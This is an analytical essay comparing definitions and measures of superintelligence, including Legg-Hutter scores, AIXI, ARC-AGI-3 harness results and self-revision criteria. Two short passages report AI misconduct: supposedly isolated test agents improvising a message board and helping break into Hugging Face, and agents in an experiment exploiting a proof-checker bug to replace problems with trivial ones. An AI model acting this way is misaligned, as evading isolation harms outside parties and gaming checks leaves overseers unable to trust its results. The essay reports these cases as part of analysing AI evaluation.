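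An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for each side. During security tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another improvised a message board and posted 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of them then helped break into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues present this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on shared false beliefs instead of doing their assigned tasks. But it also suggests that hundreds of agents can organise themselves around a common goal, even if nobody gave it to them.

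### Could a mind be better in kind?

Bostrom's quality superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees or dolphins. Presumably neither a chimpanzee's brain running a million times faster nor a million chimpanzees would discover physics. Bostrom also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise or hum a simple tune although they think normally in most other ways. This suggests that some abilities depend on specific mental equipment as well as general processing power. There may be abilities that no human has, and a mind with them might have thoughts we could never follow.

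The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding is already universal, so no AI could understand things that people never could. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper can also carry out the steps of any program, so no machine can compute anything that is in principle beyond a person. Deutsch adds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, an AI could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can extend our own with computers.

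The first part of this argument is sound but proves less than Deutsch needs. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Similarly, someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might not understand its ideas. Being able to run every program is also different from being able to think of every program. A cheap laptop is a universal computer, but nobody expects it to come up with new theories by itself.

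So Deutsch's conclusion depends on the further claim that people can create or understand any explanation. In its favour, people have repeatedly invented new concepts to understand things far outside everyday experience, such as quantum mechanics. Deutsch would also say that the chimpanzee comparison fails because humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't, and that there is no higher one. But past successes can't rule out that some explanations are beyond us, because we would not have noticed the ones we missed.

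Chess shows how hard it would be to find out whether something is beyond human understanding. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in some of these positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. A person can verify each move, but even grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of them. The moves may have an explanation that humans can't understand, as Bostrom's view allows, or there may be no explanation except a very long calculation.

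Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. A modern AI chip can carry out roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person doing one operation per second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. Deutsch replies that people can use computers too, but then AI is being compared with people and whatever tools they have, so the baseline again moves as the tools improve.

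DeepMind's definition avoids the dispute because it considers only results. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones:

- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- larger working memory
- the ability to move between computers
- exact copying
- direct sharing of experience

None of these requires a new kind of thought, and together they could be enough to outperform a research field. Genewein and colleagues also mention Neil Lawrence's argument that a difference in kind might favour humans. Because people can only communicate slowly, they have to compress what they know into abstractions and build detailed models of the world and of each other, which a machine that can transmit everything may never need to do.

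### What the proofs of 2026 and a test from 1911 could show

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes proofs of two famous mathematical conjectures that researchers at AI companies released within a week in late November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI then posted separate proofs, five hours apart, that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. That question had been open for 47 years.

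Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so its proof shows that AI can now help solve problems that a whole field of experts could not. This comes close to meeting DeepMind's standard, though only for one problem. We don't know whether tens of thousands of mathematicians could have proved it by working together for a decade, because that was never tried. A mathematician also took part in the work, and mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because computers can check proofs.

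The proofs can't settle the argument between Bostrom and Deutsch. If mathematicians can learn to follow a proof, it is within human understanding, even if no human would have found it. An incomprehensible proof would not refute Deutsch either. A person could still check its steps one at a time, and it might be incomprehensible only because no simple idea lies behind it. Stronger evidence for Bostrom would be a concept that AI systems used easily to solve many kinds of problems but that experts couldn't grasp after decades of teaching. Even then, Deutsch could say that the experts needed more time.

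Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

By 1911 much of the material for general relativity was available. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The missing step was to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time.

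Success would be strong evidence that AI can make a major conceptual advance without having read about it. This would count against what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Under this hypothesis, systems trained on human concepts may be able to recombine them but not form new ones from raw data. Lerchner could still reply that the system had only combined ideas from physics with an existing branch of geometry.

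Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 would not show that an AI was superintelligent. Einstein did it in about four years, so an AI that took as long would have matched one exceptional person at one task. An AI that did it in an afternoon would be a candidate for speed superintelligence, at least in theoretical physics. Even that would not show that it could have thoughts beyond human reach, since physics students learn general relativity every year.

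Failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text exists from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Adding later text would make the test easier to run but could give away the answer. Even a misdated document or a hint from testers who already know the theory could give it away.

Genewein and colleagues describe a harder thought experiment that removes the shortage of data. They imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They are probably right, but nobody in the seventeenth century could have done so either. People needed more than two hundred years and many experiments to get there, so a model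 that failed might still be as capable as any human.

### Which tasks count, and who keeps score

Like "most" in the Levels of AGI, "virtually all tasks" has no agreed meaning, and Genewein and colleagues give no percentage. Taken literally, the requirement may also be impossible to meet. People do some tasks perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, so a system can only equal them there. If one task in ten were like this, no system could produce better results than people on more than 90 percent of tasks.

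The requirement to finish in a tenth of the time helps with such tasks, because two perfect performances can still differ in speed. But no one could meet it for a medical trial that has to follow patients for ten years. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments it couldn't simulate accurately. A workable version of the definition would therefore have to apply the time limit only to the thinking in each task, and accept a tie where nobody could do better.

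Many tasks also have no agreed score, as two other results on Bauschard's list illustrate. A Stanford physicist posted a proposal for a theory of quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian used Astra to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. A proof checker can't verify either result. Physicists may not be able to test the proposal for decades, and unless a signed drawing turns up, historians can only judge whether the attribution is persuasive.

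Human judges become less reliable when a system is better than they are. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, so the commentators could see that the move had been good. If an AI recommended an economic policy that looked equally strange, experts would have no final score to judge it by. They might reject good advice because they didn't understand it, or accept bad advice because it was well argued.

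Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of testing AI above the human level the evaluation problem, and consider it unsolved. Testers have no human solutions to compare with, and people can't check the work fast enough. One option is to have AI create and grade the tests. But even automatic checks in mathematics can go wrong. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

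The other option is to measure a system by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. This is harder to fake and doesn't require anyone to know the answers in advance, but the results can take years. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers could not confirm its prediction about how starlight bends until the solar eclipse of 1919.

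## Universal scores and speed of learning as criteria

Comparing AI with people gets harder as AI improves, because the human baseline changes with people's tools and human judges can no longer grade the AI's work. Some researchers have therefore looked for measures of intelligence that don't depend on human performance. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent on every task that a computer could set, and François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns.

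### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed these into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment decides what earns it, so almost any game, puzzle or test fits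 the framework.

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning every environment that a program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ. It has an upper limit, which is 1 in the example below.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
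- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Weighting all environments equally would not work, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to encourage agents to use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there are only two environments, a button game with a 3-bit program and a maze with a 6-bit program. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A is very good at the button game and hopeless in the maze, while agent B is decent at one and very good at the other.

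| Agent | Button game (weight 1/8) | Maze (weight 1/64) | Legg-Hutter score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.102 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores higher because a gain in the button game counts eight times as much as the same gain in the maze.

The score also depends on how long an agent spends learning. *Universal Intelligence* compares an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns, the explorer has earned 36 and the other agent 90, and the explorer catches up only at turn 640. Which agent is better depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that Legg and Hutter build this discounting into the rewards themselves, so each environment has its own balance between early and late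 success.

### AIXI and the end of the scale

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment μ as a possibility and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. If the button game and the maze were the only environments, AIXI would start by assigning the button game eight times the probability of the maze. As soon as it observed something that the button game never produces, it would assign the maze a probability of 1.

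An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its expected reward under these same weights, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. Another agent can still do better than AIXI in a particular environment. If only the left button gives reward, an agent that always presses left will do at least as well as AIXI, and better if AIXI has to try the other buttons to find out.

DeepMind's 2026 report on superintelligence, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, uses AIXI as the upper end of a continuum. It places AGI around the level of a typical human and ASI well above that, with no exact border between them. Real superintelligences could get closer and closer to AIXI but never reach it. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a way of learning, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method. Comparing it with a model already trained on much of the internet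 would be unfair unless AIXI had the same data.

A continuum ranks agents but doesn't show where superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues describe that region by comparison with human experts, so their threshold still depends on people even though their measure doesn't. The scores might not help much in locating a threshold either. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so beyond some level of complexity the remaining environments together contribute almost nothing. Two agents that have both mastered the simple environments could differ enormously on hard ones and still have nearly identical scores.

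The score is also impossible to compute. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all.

The usual reply is to approximate. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combining the results. AGI Society mentions a later version by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and can test agents that work at different speeds. AIXI also has computable approximations that improve with more computing power, though Genewein and colleagues say brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to improve steadily. I think approximation answers this objection well enough, since scientists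 estimate many quantities they can't calculate exactly.

### What counts as simple

The more serious objection is that an environment's complexity depends on the computer that runs the program. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of the definition, makes this dependence explicit by including a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On a machine with a built-in command for making mazes, the maze might take 3 bits and the button game 6. Agent A's score would then fall to 0.027 and agent B's would rise to 0.123, reversing their ranking although neither agent had changed.

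The choice of universal machine can greatly change the weights in the Legg-Hutter score, although theorists often treat it as unimportant. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, this adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, the constant is in an exponent, so an interpreter of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million, and real interpreters are far longer.

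Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed reference machines that ruin AIXI's behaviour. One of them assigns a huge weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some routine, such as always pressing left, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

Suppose this environment has ten times the weight of all the others combined. Even if every other environment gave the maximum reward after a deviation, the expected reward for deviating would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. So AIXI will keep pressing left as long as its expected reward for doing so is above 0.1. Because it never deviates, it never gets evidence that the punishment doesn't exist.

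An AIXI built for one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when testers use another. Any computable policy, including always pressing left, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

There are several possible replies, none of them complete:

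- **Choose a natural machine.** *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the machine with the fewest internal states. This would exclude contrived machines and make the score definite. But nobody has shown that the smallest machine has the right idea of simplicity, and Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the question of which machine is natural.
- **Make the agent explore.** An AIXI that sometimes tries actions for the sake of learning can escape a bad starting point. This repairs the agent but leaves the score as dependent on the machine as before.
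- **Use more data.** Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That could help an agent that would never have gathered the data itself, but again it doesn't fix the score.

Researchers also can't avoid the problem by looking for comparisons that hold under any weights. GPT-5 outranks GPT-4 under any weighting of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, because it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on some. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments, since whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that behavior.

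The constructed machines are extreme, and sensible ones might well give similar results for most agents people care about. But someone still has to choose the machine, which has the same effect as choosing the tasks on any other scale.

### Skill per unit of experience

*Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more, but the child may learn faster. Legg and Hutter answer that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence is more like the ability to adapt quickly.

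In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence entirely by how efficiently a system learns. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to what the system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks are from anything it had practised.

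Suppose three programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well. One needed ten games to learn it, another needed 10,000, and the third came with a table of good moves written by its programmer. A test of skill would give all three the same score, but Chollet's definition ranks the first one highest. The third has learned nothing, so its skill is evidence of the programmer's intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score would still give the third program credit for that skill, because it subtracts nothing for knowledge that an agent's designers built in.

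Prior knowledge is also the hardest part of Chollet's definition to measure. A large language model has read far more than any person, and there is no agreed way to convert that reading into an equivalent number of games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small model scored 35.69 percent on Chollet's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after its developers trained it from scratch. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2 has much more skill, but the small model might still rank higher under Chollet's definition, depending on how much GPT-6.2's reading counts against it.

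### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unexplained turn-based games, is the best-known attempt to measure learning of this kind. Its developer, ARC Prize, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how much it completes and how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

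An ordinary person scores below 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two versions of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Under the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

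| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had explained why the harness matters, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced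 about a sixth as much output.

This probably also explains why reasoning effort made so little difference to Astra under the adapter. A model that keeps its understanding of a game needs less thought before each move than one that has to reconstruct it from notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a harsher conclusion, because Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. But most of the ability must come from Astra, since the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and similar settings got Sol only to 38.3 percent, though on a different set of games.

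Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW is also right that this comparison is flawed, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Under the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which is still a huge improvement in two months.

Which harness is better depends on the question. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with visible notes. The adapter seems closer to Chollet's definition, since people remember their thinking between moves and nobody considers that an unfair aid.

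The choice of harness can also change which model is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 percent with an adapter, and ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. Faisal reports that under the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, so by this measure it already learns more efficiently than people. By other measures, people are more efficient. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The action count also excludes what Astra learned in training.

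ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. These games test only part of that ability, because they are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal. Faisal reports that the next version, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### The case for adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a list of skills, but they object to calling any of this general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that chess is not very difficult computationally and that humans are bad at it. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and we seem general to ourselves because we can't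 perceive our blind spots.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, which is close to David Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both positions can be true, because the first describes what a brain could do without those limits, but the limits matter more for ranking real systems.

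Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the Legg-Hutter definition as infeasible. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best on every problem. This argument is weak because the theorem treats all problems as equally likely, while Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, so some agents do score higher than others. Legg and Hutter's formula is also a measure, not a target, so a system can have a score without being good at everything.

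Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a replacement for AGI. A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how fast it acquires new skills. They expect such systems to specialise, because finite resources go further on fewer tasks, and argue that different AIs should handle tasks such as protein folding and folding laundry.

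This has a real advantage over a checklist, since testers can keep inventing new tasks and never have to list every skill in advance. But several of the old choices come back:

- **Tasks.** Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. A system that learns languages quickly and surgery slowly has no single speed until someone weights the two.
- **Comparison group.** The definition still requires a system to exceed humans, although its proponents don't want human performance to be the benchmark, and it doesn't specify which humans.
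- **Unit of speed.** AlphaZero taught itself chess in nine hours, faster than any person by the clock. It played 44 million games in that time, so it was far slower than any grandmaster if experience is what counts.
- **Level reached.** One system might become competent within an hour and never improve, while another takes a month and ends up far better than any human. Speed alone doesn't rank them.

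The definition is also in some tension with the slogan, because a system that could adapt to beat humans at every human task would be extremely general before it specialised. I think the proposal is best understood as describing a general learner that produces specialists.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that today's language models are a good route to this, because errors accumulate when each step has a small chance of going wrong. With a 1 percent chance of error per step, only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps would contain no mistakes. But that calculation applies only if mistakes go uncorrected. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code during a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

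### Is fast learning a form of self-revision?

In writing those programs, Astra changed how it played without anyone telling it to. It also invented a compact notation for recording its plans and the state of a game. This looks like self-revision, but whether it is depends on what changed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another agent for the same games. It tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Nobody trains its underlying model on the test games, so during a game it learns only through its files and the text in its context window. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

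In Gong and colleagues' notation, the agent's growing files are a change in the system, S. Its basic procedure for forming and testing guesses, the updater U, stays much the same, and the game acts as the evaluator J. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) similarly describes "refinement loops", which use a feedback signal to improve a program for one puzzle at a time. Such loops are fixed-target optimisation, however quickly they work.

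AIXI shows that a system can have the highest possible Legg-Hutter score without ever changing how it learns. It always uses the same rule for updating its beliefs, the same rule for choosing actions and the same goal. It also couldn't consider rewriting itself. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is incomputable, so it falls outside the set of computable environments it reasons about and can't represent itself as part of the world. An ideal learner would have no reason to change its way of learning, but any real system has limited computing power and might gain a lot from doing so.

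Learning becomes self-revision when it changes how the system learns next time. Astra's tools come close to this, but ARC Prize describes Astra as building a new set for each game. A direct test would give a system a long series of unrelated games in random order and let it keep any notes and tools it chose. A copy that lost everything after each game would play the same series. If the first system needed fewer and fewer actions to master a new game and the copy didn't, the first would have improved its own learning, but it would not have changed what counts as winning.

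Self-revision doesn't strictly require fast learning either. Evolution produced human brains by blind trial and error over millions of years, and a program could search for better versions of itself in the same wasteful way. Fast learning matters in practice because tests can be slow. If each test took six days, like the runs in Kirgis and colleagues' study, a system that needed 1,000 consecutive tests to find an improvement would take more than 16 years, while one that could learn enough from ten would take two months.

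## Self-revision as the defining mark of superintelligence

A system can learn quickly without ever changing how it learns. On a more radical view, the defining mark of a superintelligence is its ability to revise any part of itself, including its memory, methods, tests of success and the procedure it uses to make these changes.

The argument for this view is that a fixed design limits which solutions a system can find and how it judges them. More skill brings the system closer to those limits but never past them. A system that can revise everything about itself can replace whatever part is holding it back. With enough time, it could become any fixed system or something better. That would be a difference in kind, and defining it would not require a comparison group, a list of tasks or a margin.

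The criterion has to specify which parts a system must be able to revise, because whether a system counts as "fixed" depends on how it is described. For example, a computer can run a self-rewriting program with an interpreter, a second program that carries out each instruction but never changes. One engineer could describe the two programs together as a fixed system with changing data, while another could describe the first program as something that rewrites itself completely, and both would be right.

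### Good's machine and Chalmers's argument

I. J. Good, often credited with the idea that self-revision defines superintelligence, defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 only by its performance. He inferred self-improvement from that definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than they can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, notes that Good implicitly assumes the process can repeat.

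Suppose people have built the best machine they can, M1, and it is better than they are at designing machines. M1 can then design a machine better than any they could build, so this new machine, M2, is better than M1. But M2 may be unable to design anything better than itself, in which case the intelligence explosion ends after one round.

The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this gap in 2010 with an argument that Cunningham reproduces. Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI above the human level and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. The second premise relies on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

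Much depends on the word "always". If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 73rd will be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the original. If the first gain is 10 percent but each later percentage gain is nine tenths of the one before, intelligence never reaches 2.7 times the original, however many generations follow.

To support the thesis, Chalmers suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) raises two objections, both of which seem right. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it provides no evidence about the seventieth round of improvement. It also treats intelligence and design ability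 as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

Good and Chalmers define superintelligence by performance and treat self-improvement as the way to reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to defining it by self-revision in 2007, when he described a "seed AI" as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. But a seed AI is a starting point for reaching superintelligence, and Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement only after it had acquired considerable general intelligence.

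### Level 5 of the Autonomous AI scale

Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* explicitly includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence, which is level 5 on the scale. To reach that level, a system must meet six requirements at once.

| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Lead over teams of experts | About two standard errors in every family of tasks |
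| Pace of self-improvement | Not slowing in at least 80 percent of families, and slowing only slightly in the rest |
| Coordination, accuracy of predictions and, for robots, physical skill | 0.9 each |
| Work done per dollar | 0.9 |
| Innovation, based on how often it adds useful tools and revises itself | 0.8 |
| Composite index | Two fixed steps above its value at level 4 |

The test requires statistical confidence that the agent outperforms experts, so an agent can pass with a much smaller lead than Good and Bostrom had in mind. Suppose an agent beats the experts by an average of one point out of 100, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. On 25 tasks, the lead is half a standard error and the agent fails. On 400 tasks, the same lead is two standard errors and the agent passes.

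Whether an agent's improvement is slowing depends on the scale used to measure it. If its scores rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, using the same resources for each step, the gains are shrinking, but the shortfall from a perfect score halves each time. Chojecki lets testers choose between two scales. Measured by the logarithm of the shortfall, the agent is improving steadily and passes. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, its gains are 1.10 and then 0.85, so it is slowing and fails.

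Chojecki also proves a theorem that a level 3 agent, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 with finite resources and in finite time. It has six conditions:

1. The agent's rate of self-improvement, rescaled to a number r between 0 and 1, rises by at least a(1 − r)^β per unit of resources, where a is positive and β is between 0 and 1.
2. The agent never spends resources more slowly than some minimum rate.
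3. Any ability that is still below its threshold improves by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
4. The agent keeps passing the maintenance and expansion tests.
5. It continues to add tools and revise itself at some positive rate.
6. Wherever its lead over the experts is still too small, the lead grows by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.

Conditions 3 and 6 assume most of the conclusion. If an agent's planning score is 0.7, level 4 requires 0.9, and the score is sure to rise by at least 0.01 per unit of resources until it reaches 0.9, the agent will get there within 20 units. People who doubt that baby AGI leads to superintelligence doubt that such steady improvement is guaranteed, since they expect some abilities to stall.

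Condition 1, which is meant to capture runaway improvement, can't hold indefinitely because it never lets the rate of improvement fall, and the index being improved can't exceed 1. An agent that started at 0.6 and always gained at least 0.01 per unit would pass 1 after 40 units. Chojecki could repair this by requiring the condition only until the agent reaches level 5. The proof also has a gap at the end, because condition 5 guarantees only some innovation, while level 5 requires a score of 0.8.

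Chojecki fairly describes the result as following from calculus "provided the stated conditions hold". The theorem shows that these conditions would be sufficient for an agent to get from level 3 to level 5, but it provides no evidence that any agent meets them.

### Can a system revise everything and remain itself?

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, writes that people routinely treat self-modification as constitutive of superintelligence, meaning part of what it is. This is overstated, since the works he cites for it include Good's and Chalmers's. But his main argument concerns what would follow if they were right, and he makes it with three operators, which are mathematical operations on the state of a system:

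- The update operator changes the system.
- The difference operator tells the system's parts apart and labels them.
- The self-representation operator uses those labels to build a description of the whole system.

Perrier then asks whether the order of operations matters. Take a company that sorts its staff by department. If it hires ten engineers, sorting people before or after the hiring gives the same departments. If it merges engineering with sales, sorting before the merger gives two departments and sorting afterwards gives one. When order matters in this way, the update has changed the distinctions themselves.

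Perrier proves that such a change normally spreads to the self-description, because the system builds its description from those distinctions, unless the effects happen to cancel out. When the change does spread, the system has two conflicting accounts of itself, one from carrying its old description through the update and the other from describing itself again afterwards.

A system can be said to have changed, rather than been replaced by another, only if something stays the same. For ordinary software, version histories and company records provide this continuity from outside the system. Perrier calls a system weakly self-modifying if its updates leave some structure of this kind unchanged. Under strong self-modification, updates can also alter the tests the system would use to identify itself. In general, no structure then guarantees its identity, and whether it is still the same system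 depends on what an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

Perrier has shown that unlimited self-revision may leave nothing by which a system remains the same, but not that it must. Imagine a system with four parts, in which every update swaps the first part with the second and the third with the fourth. No part stays where it is, so the system meets Perrier's formal condition for strong self-modification. But the first two parts always remain a pair, and an observer could identify the system by that pair.

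Even the weaker result raises a problem for the criterion. Measuring self-revision means comparing a system with its earlier self, and in the most extreme case there may be no fact about whether the two are the same system. A performance test avoids this problem because it examines one system at one time.

A defender could reply that a later version counts as the same system if the earlier one made it. Then a system that designed a completely different successor would also have revised itself. This fits Good's picture of machines designing better machines, but it uses the word "self" much more broadly than usual.

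No existing system fully raises the problem. Perrier concludes that Promptbreeder, which rewrites the prompts it uses to write further prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine both leave some structure fixed.

### A frozen system that outperforms a research field

To see whether superintelligence requires self-revision, suppose a company trains a system that meets DeepMind's standard, outperforming tens of thousands of experts at virtually every task in a tenth of the time. The company then makes the system's files read-only and erases its notes after each task. The system designs a new drug on Monday and proves a famous conjecture on Tuesday, but neither task changes it.

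This system is superintelligent by DeepMind's standard but not by Chojecki's. It would pass the test for slowing down, because a flat line doesn't slow, but its innovation score would be zero. If an engineer then unlocked the files and the system began to revise itself, it could eventually meet Chojecki's standard without beating the experts at any additional task.

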